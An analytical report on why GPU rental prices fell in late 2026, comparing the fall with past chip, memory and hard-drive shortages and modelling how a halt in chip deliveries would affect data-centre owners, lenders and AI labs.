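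Prices also depended on the size of the order. Until November, SpaceX charged customers renting small clusters of Blackwell chips about $15 to $15.50 an hour, while large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid $10 to $12. An index of small deals would have been nearly 40 per cent higher than an index of large ones, even with the same seller and chips.

S&P Global, which already publishes benchmark prices for oil and gas, began publishing prices for GPU compute on 1 December. According to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, it now publishes 16 prices a day. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, with separate prices for on-demand service and service that the provider can interrupt, each given per hour and per million tokens. Separating the two kinds of service should make the prices easier to interpret, but they don't cover the long contracts under which most chips are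 rented.

### The fall in November

Rents began to fall in the autumn. In late November SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown, citing SpaceX as its main example. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reported that SpaceX had cut its small-cluster price to roughly what its large customers were paying. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate of $6.53.

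At the start of December, 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reported a wider measure from SemiAnalysis. It found that contract prices for the B300 and the GB300, which joins B300 GPUs to Nvidia's own conventional processors, fell 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths.

| Chip | What fell | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Ornn's index of deals | −24% | Mid-October to late November |
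| H200 | Ornn's index of deals | −16% | Early to late November |
| B200 | Ornn's index of deals | −9% | Early to late November |
| B300 and GB300 | SemiAnalysis's contract prices | −10% | November |
| Blackwell, small clusters | SpaceX's asking price | −20% to −35% | Reported in late November |

Compute was still very expensive after these falls. The B200's rental price had fallen by less than a quarter of the amount it had risen since late August. The H200 rented for $6.53 an hour, more than three times the early-March price implied by Tunguz's figures. SpaceX's new price of $10 to $12 an hour comes to about $42 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, already near the top of the range Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI to pay in 2028. At $10 an hour, a GPU that cost $62,500 to install would pay for itself in less than nine months, before running costs.

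### More chips for short contracts

For most of 2026, contracts of under three years were hard to get. SemiAnalysis found that labs and hyperscalers, which could raise money more easily, had taken almost all the new chips under contracts of up to five years. So few chips were left for everyone else that a small number of deals set the prices of shorter contracts. 华尔街见闻 reports that by late 2026, three new sources were about to add supply to that shorter-term market. The last column converts their power into GPUs, at 480 per megawatt.

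| Source | Power | Approximate number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AICP programme with several neoclouds | Over 600 megawatts | Over 288,000 |
| SpaceX's new data centres | Up to 3,000 megawatts | Up to 1,440,000 |
| Chips freed by the US rule on remote access | About 300 megawatts | 144,000 |

The SpaceX figure is probably too high, because the company will need some of those chips for its own models. But customers could already book 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate over the price, which had rarely been possible earlier in the year.

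These sources increased the number of chips customers could rent on short contracts, but they don't necessarily add to the world's total supply. JPMorgan estimated in June, according to Parekh, that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and its total may already include chips for SpaceX and Nvidia's partners. Suppose the world has 100 chips, with 90 on long contracts and 10 on short ones. If two of the 90 become available on short contracts, the supply in that market grows by 20 per cent while the world total stays at 100. At a price elasticity of 1, rent in the short-contract market falls by 17 per cent.

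SemiAnalysis says the number of deals rose sharply as prices fell. This is the best evidence that extra supply caused the fall, because if customers had lost interest, there would have been fewer deals as well as lower prices. SemiAnalysis arranges some of these deals, so it should be well placed to know. But it also benefits from a busy market, and its report doesn't give the number of deals.

Data centres may not have room for all the chips due in 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), an October report from SemiAnalysis, defends the firm's forecast of 43 gigawatts of new data centres that year against the investor Brad Gerstner's guess of about 25. The report argues that just 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished, will provide over 24 gigawatts. At 480,000 GPUs per gigawatt, 43 gigawatts would hold about 21 million chips, close to JPMorgan's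 forecast of shipments, while 25 gigawatts would hold only 12 million. If Gerstner is right, chips could pile up in warehouses while the ones already running stayed scarce. This comparison is rough because many chips use less power than the GB300 assumed here, and data centres also do other work.

### The rule on remote access

In November the United States barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in South-East Asia. The data centres' owners lost their Chinese customers and had to look for others. Parekh expects this to leave more chips for American labs, at least in the short term.

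The rule took a group of customers out of the market. For everyone still allowed to rent, this has much the same effect on rents as adding chips. It freed about 144,000 GPUs, well under 1 per cent of the 23.3 million chips JPMorgan expects suppliers to ship in 2027. The freed GPUs could still matter a great deal in the market for short contracts, where they are about seven times the 20,000 GB300s on offer for February.

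The timing suggests that the rule wasn't the main cause. Ornn's B300 index peaked in mid-October, before the rule came out, although some owners may have expected it. The rule's effect should also fade once the freed chips have new tenants, because it will keep freeing more only if Chinese companies would otherwise have rented a growing number of chips abroad.

### Weaker demand or tighter credit

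Some customers turned out to have more compute than they needed. Brokers said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers they had committed to, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said chipmakers were projecting more chips than his company expected to use, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

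But unused servers don't prove that demand has fallen. Earlier in the year, customers had good reason to keep chips they weren't using, because they might not have been able to get more later. That reason disappeared when chips for 2027 became easier to book. A start-up with 100 chips and work for 80 could give up the other 20 and still use as much compute as before.

Anthropic's decision about the H200s is also ambiguous. A lab that expects newer chips has little reason to renew a lease on older ones, which produce far fewer tokens for the money. If that explains the decision, the 2025 forecast was early but partly right, since older chips do lose their best customers when enough new ones arrive. Even so, SpaceX's asking price was about two and a half times what an H200 had cost in early March.

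Tighter credit could push rents up or down. If start-ups can't raise money, they rent fewer chips, and an owner with large debts may accept a low rent to fill its data centre. But a neocloud that can't borrow also buys fewer chips, which raises rents later. SemiAnalysis argues that lenders still depend on hyperscalers to guarantee rental deals, and that projects will run out of funding once the hyperscalers can't guarantee any more. Few lenders would finance a data centre without a long contract, which helps to explain why so few chips were available on short contracts for most of the year, but not why rents fell in November. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius dropped 11 per cent on the day SemiAnalysis warned its clients, so some of the financial trouble probably followed the fall in rents instead of causing it.

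### Large clusters and small ones

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that prices were falling for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising, some sharply, for large clusters with fast connections between the chips. EconoTimes reported that SpaceX's own average price per GPU was rising.

This is compatible with SpaceX's price cut. Suppose it rents 90 per cent of its chips to large customers, whose price rises from $10.50 to $11.50, and 10 per cent to small ones, whose price falls from $15 to $11. Its average price rises from $10.95 to $11.45. Prices for the two groups could plausibly move in opposite directions, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. A lab can't replace one well-connected cluster with ten small ones in different places, but a company that serves a small model often can.

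Musk had an interest in compute prices as both a supplier and a customer. SpaceX earns billions from renting out chips, so he had reason to play down any fall in their price. He was also trying to rent GB300s from others to run SpaceX's own model, Grok, so that all the capacity the company hadn't rented out at its Colossus 2 data centre could be used for training. He wanted only chips that were already powered and running, not capacity due later, which suggests that chips weren't plentiful everywhere.

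SemiAnalysis's figures don't settle whether Musk is right. The 10 per cent fall it reports is an average across B300 and GB300 contracts, and no published index separates large clusters from small ones. If he is right, prices rose for large clusters and fell by more than 10 per cent for small ones.

### Futures and forward prices

Each of CME's planned H100 and B200 futures contracts would cover 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). To fix the cost of 1,000 H100s for a year, a lab would need 12,000 contracts.

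CME could not begin trading compute futures in October as planned because the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), extended its review to 9 November. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026) explains that the regulator feared manipulation because companies negotiate most rents in private and a large supplier might be able to move the index. SpaceX's price cut shows why this concern is reasonable. According to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (2026), CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review when the prediction-market company Kalshi already offered something similar.

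The planned futures may not protect customers against increases in the price that matters most to them. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that the futures would follow on-demand rents at neoclouds. The customers who account for most spending, however, have longer contracts. Suppose a company knew in October 2025 that it would need 1,000 H100s for a year from March. By March the one-year rate had risen by $0.65 per GPU-hour, which added $5.7 million to its bill. A futures contract tied to an index that behaved like SemiAnalysis's composite would have lost it another $0.35 million, because that index fell by four cents. A contract tied to Silicon Data's index, which rose in 2026, would have offered some protection, but perhaps not enough.

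Without an established futures market, offers for later delivery are the best substitute for futures prices. The businesses in SiliconANGLE's April report were paying extra to secure chips for later, but in November SpaceX was offering H200s for early 2027 at 23 per cent less than the rate at the time. For a one-year rental, that price would be fair if tenants expected H200 rents to fall steadily from about $6 at the start of 2027 to $4 by the end.

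This apparent reversal is consistent with customers expecting chips to become easier to find. But SpaceX is only one seller, and it had 50,000 chips to rent out at once. Before November, its large Blackwell customers paid about 28 per cent less than its small ones. A similar discount could explain the entire gap between $5 and $6.53, even if customers expected no fall in rents.

### How much did expectations matter?

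Ornn's index for the B300, which Tunguz treats as a spot price, fell 24 per cent from mid-October, compared with 10 per cent for SemiAnalysis's contracts in November. The two figures cover different deals and periods, but they make it hard to believe that news about 2027 was the only cause. Such news alone should have lowered the price of contracts that ran through 2027 and left the price of chips rented for immediate use about the same.

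Expectations may still have contributed to the fall in current rents. Start-ups that no longer feared a shortage could give up idle chips, and owners who expected more competition in 2027 had reason to sign tenants quickly. SemiAnalysis gave the second reason for SpaceX's cut. Most of SpaceX's leases are short, and some large customers can leave on 90 days' notice, so waiting until Nvidia's next chips arrived would have left it badly exposed to that competition. In March, by contrast, neoclouds had held out for better offers.

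Forecasts alone seem to have had little effect on rents. In June, JPMorgan published its estimate for 2027, and rents then rose for months. The market may have priced in the forecast at once, with unexpected demand pushing rents up afterwards. But rents began to fall only around the time customers could book specific chips for specific dates. A customer who can sign for 20,000 GB300s in February can bargain much harder than one who has read that millions of chips are coming.

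Prices most likely fell in November because more chips became available on short contracts, with the remote-access rule and some unwanted servers adding to the supply. Expectations about 2027 made both owners and customers less willing to hold chips back. The available prices aren't enough to work out how much each cause contributed, because the causes all changed within about six weeks.

A stall would probably raise prices sharply in the same market. In the earlier example, where only 10 of 100 chips rent on short contracts, losing two of those 10 would raise the rent on the rest by 25 per cent at an elasticity of 1. Labs with five-year contracts would keep paying the agreed price, so customers on short contracts would bear the whole increase.

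## What did earlier shortages of chips and memory do to prices?

AI chip deliveries have not yet stalled, so the closest evidence of how a stall would affect prices comes from shortages of memory, hard drives and cars. The table lists five of these shortages.

| Shortage | What was lost | Price rise | How long it lasted | Who went short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resin plant explosion, 1993 | About half of Japan's output of a resin used to seal chips, for four months | Spot memory: about 130% in four weeks | Disputed: several weeks to two years | Small PC makers |
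| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 | About six days of TSMC's output | PC memory: 25% or more | Deliveries almost normal after six weeks | PC makers |
| Thai floods, 2011 | About 30% of world hard-drive shipments in one quarter | Hard drives: up to 38% | About two years | PC makers and online shops |
| Car chip shortage, 2021 | About 2 million US new-car sales, compared with 2019 | Used cars: about 40% in a year | Prices still 24% higher after two years | Carmakers and new-car buyers |
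| Memory shortage, 2025 and 2026 | Factory space that memory makers moved to HBM | Ordinary memory: roughly threefold in six months | Not over in late 2026 | Phone and PC makers |

### Fear of a shortage in 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion shut a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan. The plant made a resin used in the plastic housings of most chips, and news reports put its share of world supply at about 60 per cent. Tech Monitor, a technology news service, reported that within about a week distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33. It called the rise a panic.

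No chipmaker had run out of resin. Dataquest (1993), a market research firm, found that North American users had enough for eight to ten weeks, and it expected no effect on the industry for four to six months. Its sources thought the remaining resin would go first to Japanese users, then to American and finally to Korean users.

The fear had some basis, though. According to Dataquest, Sumitomo's four Japanese competitors could make 10,000 tonnes a year and were already making 8,800. Their spare 1,200 tonnes could have replaced only 16 per cent of the 7,500 tonnes Sumitomo had been making. In August Sumitomo said it had arranged to buy resin equal to more than half its usual output from other Japanese producers, so those producers must have run their plants harder than normal or taken resin from other customers. Hitachi expected stocks to run low after October.

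Dow Chemical had closed its own resin plant in 1991 and could have restarted it for $3 million to $5 million. But Tech Monitor reported that Dow would do so only if Sumitomo agreed to buy five years' output, and Sumitomo was reluctant. Memory makers now seek the same protection through take-or-pay contracts.

Sumitomo reopened the plant after about four months, before the resin ran out. The American chip industry's trade association then announced that it had avoided a shortage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. The association also suspected that worried customers had placed extra orders in July and August. In July American chipmakers received $1.12 of new orders for every dollar of chips they shipped, but by October this had fallen to $1.00.

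Fear therefore raised prices much more than lost output did, but it wasn't the only cause. PC Week's *DRAM Redux?* (1993) reported a memory shortage and rising prices a week before the explosion. According to press reports quoted by Gwern, large companies' average spot price rose from $37 in May to $55 after the explosion, while one dealer's average spot price rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. The same reports said large PC makers with long contracts expected their costs to rise by about $30 a machine, while small PC makers expected a rise of $100 to $150.

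Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. A memory distributor interviewed in the Los Angeles Times' *Kobe Quake Artificially Jolted Prices for Memory Chips, Analysts Speculate* remembered little effect after several weeks. In StorageNewsletter, the analyst Jim Handy said he believed the fire turned a mild shortage into a severe one that lasted until the end of 1995, although he thought other factors explained why it lasted so long. Both could be right if the panic faded quickly and the older shortage continued. Wholesale memory chips cost $10.85 in early 1993 and $12.73 two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

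Smaller scares followed the same course. Memory prices rose almost 30 per cent after the Kobe earthquake of 1995, although the distributor Viking Components said its supplies from Japanese factories hadn't changed. Prices then fell most of the way back. After an earthquake in Taiwan in 2024, Samsung and SK Hynix stopped quoting memory prices even though neither makes DRAM there, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan earthquake spares DRAM and foundry production*.

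A real loss of output can also have only a short effect on prices if other factories make up for it. In September 2013 a fire damaged SK Hynix's memory factory in Wuxi, China, and spot prices rose 40 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Industry Analysis and Outlook* (2013). SK Hynix then made more memory in South Korea, and Samsung also raised its output. By late November the price of one common chip had fallen 9 per cent from its peak, although TrendForce (2013) didn't expect the Wuxi factory to recover fully until early 2014.

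### From shortage to glut and back

High memory prices in the mid-1990s led chipmakers to build new factories. The Los Angeles Times' *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Up Prices* (1995) reported that in March 1995 some chips cost up to 60 per cent more than in existing contracts, and that Texas Instruments, Micron and Samsung were all expanding. The journalist Andrew Lawrence later reported that three years of building had left the world with 15 to 20 per cent too much capacity. At one point, a memory chip that cost $7 or $8 to make sold for less than $6.

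Several makers then closed factories, and memory became scarce again. Arthur (1999) reported in *Shortage of chips could add 10% to PC prices* that by 17 September 1999 memory prices had quadrupled since July and doubled in a week. He attributed the rise to the closures and to problems in making a new generation of chips.

Four days later a major earthquake struck Taiwan. TSMC (1999) said its backup power let it shut down its machines in an orderly way. Semiconductor Digest reported that wafer output was back to 20 per cent of normal on the fifth day and 90 per cent on the eighth. If output rose steadily between those days, TSMC lost about six days' production, less than 2 per cent of a year's output. The disruption was far milder than the month-long closure in the earlier example.

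Most of the rise in memory prices came before the earthquake, although CIOL's *PC prices are rising* treated the earthquake as the trigger for higher PC prices. The article also reported that Dell was fitting less memory in its machines. Demand from other buyers mattered too. According to I-Connect007, phone makers were still paying much more for memory than PC makers in early November, when Taiwanese PC makers saw an end to the delays.

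### Hard drives after the Thai floods

The 2011 floods in Thailand are a better test of a large physical loss. Thailand made 40 to 45 per cent of the world's hard drives, and the floods directly affected nearly half of that capacity, according to CDRinfo's *Thai Floods Expected To Hurt PCs In 2012*. World shipments fell by about 30 per cent in the following quarter. This exceeded the roughly 20 per cent of world capacity directly affected, probably because the floods also closed component factories and roads.

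*The flood that caused a drought* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Talavera and Vu, 2023) tracked monthly hard drive prices at American online shops. Western Digital, the largest drive maker, stopped production in Thailand on 21 October. Within a month, shops were raising prices on drives they already had in stock. By the fourth month, the number of offers for Western Digital's drives had fallen by nearly 60 per cent. Offers for other makers' drives fell by 24 per cent, although their factories had kept running, because customers had switched to them. Supplies in the shops hadn't recovered after nine months.

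If prices rose 38 per cent when shipments fell 30 per cent, the elasticity of demand was about 1.1, close to the value of 1 used in many of the earlier examples. The estimate is rough because 38 per cent was a peak in one country's online shops and many people could delay replacing their old drives.

After the Thai floods, hard drive prices recovered much more slowly than production. Eddy (2012), in *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*, reported a forecast that production would recover by the third quarter of 2012 but prices would not until 2014. Backblaze, an online backup company that Gwern quotes, paid 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and as much as 6 cents afterwards, and did not pay 4 cents again until September 2013.

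Even then, Backblaze was paying about 80 per cent more per gigabyte than the trend before the floods implied. Its cost per gigabyte had fallen 45 per cent between January 2009 and January 2011, and another fall of that size would have brought it down to 2.2 cents by September 2013. Buyers of AI chips also rely on steady improvement, so a stall could cost them a lot even if the price of a given chip never rose.

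Mergers may also have contributed to the delay. Western Digital and Seagate were absorbing competitors they had bought, which left customers with fewer suppliers. Drive makers had higher profit margins a year after the floods than before them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand's Flood*.

### Used cars in 2021

Carmakers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. When demand for cars returned, carmakers couldn't get enough chips. Americans bought about 15 million new cars and light trucks in 2021, compared with 17 million in 2019. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, new-car prices rose 12.2 per cent and used-car prices rose 40.5 per cent in the year to January 2022.

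The missing 2 million vehicles were less than 1 per cent of those on American roads. But most owners don't sell in a given year, so people who couldn't find a new car had to compete for the few used ones on sale. Government payments during the pandemic had also raised demand. Used-car prices fell by 11.6 per cent over the following year but were still about 24 per cent higher than in January 2021.

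A shortage can turn an asset that normally loses value into one that gains it. If a car usually loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, but prices for cars of any given age rise 40 per cent, its owner gains 19 per cent. If an AI chip usually loses 25 per cent, the same rise means its owner gains only 5 per cent. Fast obsolescence therefore limits the gain from a temporary shortage, but it would matter less in a lasting halt, when no better chips arrive.

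### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The present memory shortage began because memory makers moved factory space to HBM, not because of an accident. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) cites a forecast that AI will use about 20 per cent of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. If a maker moves 20 of its 100 wafers to HBM, its output of ordinary memory falls by 20 per cent. It gains only a third as many bits of HBM as it gave up, because HBM takes more wafer area per bit.

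Contract prices for DRAM could triple in the first half of 2026 partly because memory is a small share of a device's price. Suppose a $300 phone contains $40 of memory. If the price of memory triples and the phone maker passes on the extra cost, the phone costs $380, or 27 per cent more.

Chiam and colleagues expected consumer device shipments to fall by 10 to 15 per cent. If each device kept the same amount of memory, that fall implies an elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.15, far lower than the estimate for hard drives after the floods. This is a rough figure, because higher prices weren't the only influence on sales.

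Manufacturers can also put less memory in each device. Ke, who works for the PC parts maker GIGABYTE, analyses a memory module with half the usual number of chips. With current chips, this module could hold as little as 8 gigabytes, while a standard one holds at least 16. Ke estimates that the design would slow tasks that move a lot of data by 40 to 60 per cent, but office work by less than 10 per cent.

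Higher memory prices also raised the cost of AI servers. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that by November 2026 server makers were raising prices by up to 45 per cent months after customers had signed contracts. Some servers with conventional processors and a lot of memory had tripled in cost. Financial firms building data centres were still paying because, as one source put it, "the compute is valuable".

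The effect on a data centre's owner depends on its rental contracts. If the price of the earlier $3 million rack rose by 45 per cent, the total cost, including the rack's share of the building, would rise from $4.5 million to $5.85 million. An owner who rented out the GPUs at SpaceX's November price of $10 an hour would earn back the extra $1.35 million in less than three months. But if the owner had already agreed to rent them out for five years at $2.45 an hour, its annual return would fall from 15 per cent to less than 5, which is probably below its borrowing costs.

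An owner without a fixed rent could instead raise it to about $3.08 an hour, 26 per cent more than before, to keep the 15 per cent return. Whether customers would pay that depends on how scarce chips are, because a higher server price raises rents only if it leads builders to install fewer chips or if customers have no cheaper choice. These figures assume the largest increase Ferreira reports, and many buyers will have paid less.

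Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) reported that by July memory buyers were in talks about buying cheaper memory from Chinese companies, some of which the Pentagon had blacklisted. SK Hynix and Samsung had also announced large expansions. Memory shares fell sharply in the same week, but other AI shares fell too, so Axios was unsure whether investors were reacting to the prospect of more supply.

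### How AI chips differ

In 1993, buyers who feared a shortage could stockpile memory modules. Computing time can't be stored, so a similar scare about AI chips should affect the prices of chips and long-term contracts more than current rental prices.

Long contracts would also slow the effect of a shortage on what most customers pay. In the study of the Thai floods, shops changed about half of their hard-drive prices in a typical month, whereas the rent in a long contract stays fixed. If 100 chips each rent for $3, and the rent doubles on 10 of them but is fixed on the other 90, the average rent rises by only 10 per cent. There are so few large buyers that one lab can change the price for everyone else by giving up or renewing a contract, which no single PC owner could do in 2011.

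The low elasticity for memory probably doesn't apply to AI chips, because chip rent makes up a much larger share of the price of AI output than memory does of the price of a phone.

Other suppliers helped to end several of the earlier shortages. When fire damaged SK Hynix's Wuxi factory in 2013, the company had other factories and Samsung could make equivalent memory. AI chip designers have no comparable alternative to TSMC, which made 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Losing TSMC's factories would probably keep prices high for much longer than the Wuxi fire did.

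None of these shortages was as severe as a halt in chip deliveries. Even after the Thai floods, the drives missing from the worst quarter equalled only about 7.5 per cent of a year's shipments. The present memory shortage is closer to flat deliveries, because factories are still running but the supply of ordinary memory can't keep up with demand.

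## What would a stall do to half-built data centres, their owners and AI progress?

If chip deliveries stopped, chip rents would rise, but the owner of a data centre with half its chips would have only half the planned number to rent out. Whether the owner stayed in business would depend on the rents it had already agreed for those chips, and on what it had promised lenders and customers about the chips that hadn't arrived.

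### A one-gigawatt site with half its chips

A hypothetical neocloud planned to spend $30 billion on a one-gigawatt site, with $10 billion for the building and its power supply and $20 billion for 480,000 GPUs. When deliveries stop, the building is ready but only 240,000 GPUs have arrived. The neocloud borrowed the whole cost at 8 per cent, close to the 7.9 per cent CoreWeave pays on average, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). It repays the building loan over 20 years and the chip loan over five, in equal yearly payments. Under its power contract, it also pays $0.2 billion a year for electricity the missing chips would have used.

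| $ billion a year | All chips | Half the chips | No chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building loan | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Chip loan | 5.01 | 2.50 | 0 |
| Running the chips | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Unused electricity | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total cost | 7.36 | 4.39 | 1.42 |
| Revenue at $2.45 per GPU-hour | 10.30 | 5.15 | 0 |
| Surplus | 2.94 | 0.76 | −1.42 |
| Break-even rent per GPU-hour | $1.75 | $2.09 | None |

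The $2.45 rent is the earlier estimate for a long offtake agreement. IREN's five-year contract with Microsoft works out at a similar rate, about $2.30.

Losing half the chips raises the break-even rent by only 19 per cent, because the neocloud doesn't pay for chips it never received. But its surplus falls by almost three-quarters, and it would need a rent of about $3.49 to earn what it planned. If the equipment had cost $40 billion, the break-even rent would rise by 11 per cent, because the building would be a smaller part of the total cost.

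Lenders also want a margin of safety. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) describes a loan that requires the borrower to keep a debt-service coverage ratio, which is cash left after running costs divided by loan payments due, of at least 1.35. The invented site would have a ratio of 1.49 with all its chips but only 1.22 with half of them, so it would fall below the minimum while still making money. To meet the minimum with half its chips, it would need a rent of about $2.67.

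A refund could do much more damage. If the customer had paid 20 per cent of a five-year contract in advance, as Microsoft did with IREN, the neocloud would have received $10.3 billion. Refunding the half paid for the missing chips would cost $5.15 billion, a year's revenue from the chips it has. The neocloud would probably have already spent the money on construction.

Some contracts let customers cancel delayed orders. OpenAI can cancel an order with CoreWeave after 30 days of delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control, and recover any fees paid for services it hasn't received. Meta's contract has a similar clause, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026), a financial newsletter article that studies CoreWeave's filings.

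Customers may prefer to wait, especially if nobody else has chips either. According to Fortune (2025), when a developer fell behind on one of CoreWeave's data centres in late 2025, the customer accepted later delivery and extended the contract, so the contract kept its full value. That delay affected only one building, though, and in a worldwide halt a customer might still want its advance back to bid for chips already running elsewhere.

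According to a broker's estimate in 中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), delivering a quarter late pushes a neocloud project's return below its cost of capital. In the earlier example of a rack that earned 15 per cent a year, losing the first three months' rent would cut the return to about 12 per cent. The broker must therefore have assumed lower profits or a higher cost of capital.

Sites that signed customers late in 2026 could better withstand a shortfall in chips. By then, CoreWeave's four- and five-year contracts brought in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, or roughly $4.80 to $5.90 per GPU-hour. At $4.80, a site with half its chips would earn about as much as a full site at $2.45.

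### Who gains and who loses?

Four companies each expect to have 2,000 chips next year, at a rent of $3 an hour per chip. If chip supply halts, each will have only 1,000, and the market rent will double to $6.

| Company | Planned for the year | In the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud with short contracts | Receives $53 million | Receives $53 million |
| Neocloud with a five-year contract | Receives $53 million | Receives $26 million |
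| Lab with a five-year lease | Pays $53 million | Pays $26 million |
| Start-up renting by the month | Pays $53 million | Pays $53 million |

The neocloud with short contracts earns its planned revenue from half as many chips, and never has to buy the other half. CoreWeave has already sold short contracts in a rising market. Its managers said that prices rose about 25 per cent in July 2026 and another 10 per cent later that quarter, and its short contracts brought in more than $40 million per megawatt a year. But rents may fall just as quickly when deliveries resume.

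The neocloud with a five-year contract would benefit from a halt only when the contract ends, and only if its chips still work and nobody can replace them. In a glut, it would be the safer of the two neoclouds. SemiAnalysis listed companies about to add capacity among the winners when rents rose in early 2026, but a halt would hurt them because that capacity wouldn't arrive.

The lab saves $26 million compared with the market price, but it has only half the computing it planned for. It usually owes no rent on the missing chips, because a take-or-pay contract covers only capacity that the supplier makes available. A lab that leases the building itself takes more risk. Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf, for example, costs about $950 million a year whether or not Anthropic has chips to fill the space.

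The start-up is in the worst position. It gets half the computing for the same money, and a provider with a long queue may prefer a customer who will sign a three-year contract. The start-up's best response is to switch to a smaller model.

Having its own chip design would do little to protect a hyperscaler if production in Taiwan halted, because TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips too. The design would help more if some chips were still arriving. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and Nvidia sells it for $40,000, a hyperscaler with an equivalent design could offer much more for scarce wafers and memory and still pay less than $40,000 per chip. It could also move chips between its own products and its cloud customers. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres from their operating cash, as Global Data Center Hub notes, so they could carry empty buildings longer than a neocloud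 could.

The effect on Nvidia depends on how complete the stall is. If it planned to sell 175 chips at a profit of $30,000 each but could make only 100, it would have to raise the price by 56 per cent, from $40,000 to $62,500, to earn the same total profit. Buyers might pay that. In a complete halt, Nvidia would have nothing to sell and might still owe money to suppliers whose factories were working. For example, if TSMC stopped production and memory makers didn't, Nvidia could owe tens of billions of dollars for memory and have no processors to use it with.

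Nvidia has also taken on some of the risk of empty buildings through its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A phase of the campus that never got that far would cost Nvidia nothing. If deliveries stopped after a lease had begun, Nvidia might have to pay rent on a building with few of its chips in it.

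### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave buys many of its chips with loans secured on the chips and on a customer's contract. For each deal, it sets up a separate company that owns the chips and receives the customer's payments. Lenders take what they are owed from those payments first, and CoreWeave gets the rest. They advance the loan in stages as equipment is deployed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* that seven such loans covered between 60 and 90 per cent of the equipment's cost.

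Three loans from 2026 show how much the customer's credit matters. The terms come from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026), a CoreWeave announcement (2026), and 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). SOFR is the benchmark rate for dollar loans.

| Loan | Size | Interest | Length | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
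| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR plus 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | 6 years | Meta |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR plus 4.5 points | 5.5 years | Two companies with weaker credit |
| December 2026 | $4.35 billion | SOFR plus 3 points | 6 years | Meta |

Lenders charged three-quarters of a percentage point more in December than in March for a loan backed by the same customer, but they offered to lend more than $10 billion. CoreWeave's own credit is far weaker than Meta's. Its unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9 per cent in late November, when Meta had just borrowed for five years at 5.85 per cent. If financed at 17.9 per cent, the half-equipped site would need $2.81 per GPU-hour to break even, more than its contract pays. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast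 rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

A halt would make the chips that secure lenders' loans more valuable. In the earlier scenario with an elasticity of 1, a chip's value rose by 124 per cent. If the invented neocloud had borrowed $8 billion against its $10 billion of chips, those chips would be worth $22.4 billion, so a lender could easily recover its money by seizing and selling them. But a buyer would pay that much only if it were not bound by the old five-year contract. If it had to keep renting the chips out at $2.45, they would be worth little more than before.

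Running a seized cluster would also be difficult. Lenders to xAI have the right to take over its Colossus data centre and rent it out until they recover their money. In *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, McNulty (2026) doubts that they would want to, because a cluster's value depends on the engineers who keep it working. She puts the failure rate of data-centre GPUs at about 9 per cent a year. If nobody could repair or replace the failed GPUs, a cluster of 240,000 would shrink to about 181,000 in three years. A halt would make spare parts scarce, so skilled engineers would be worth even more.

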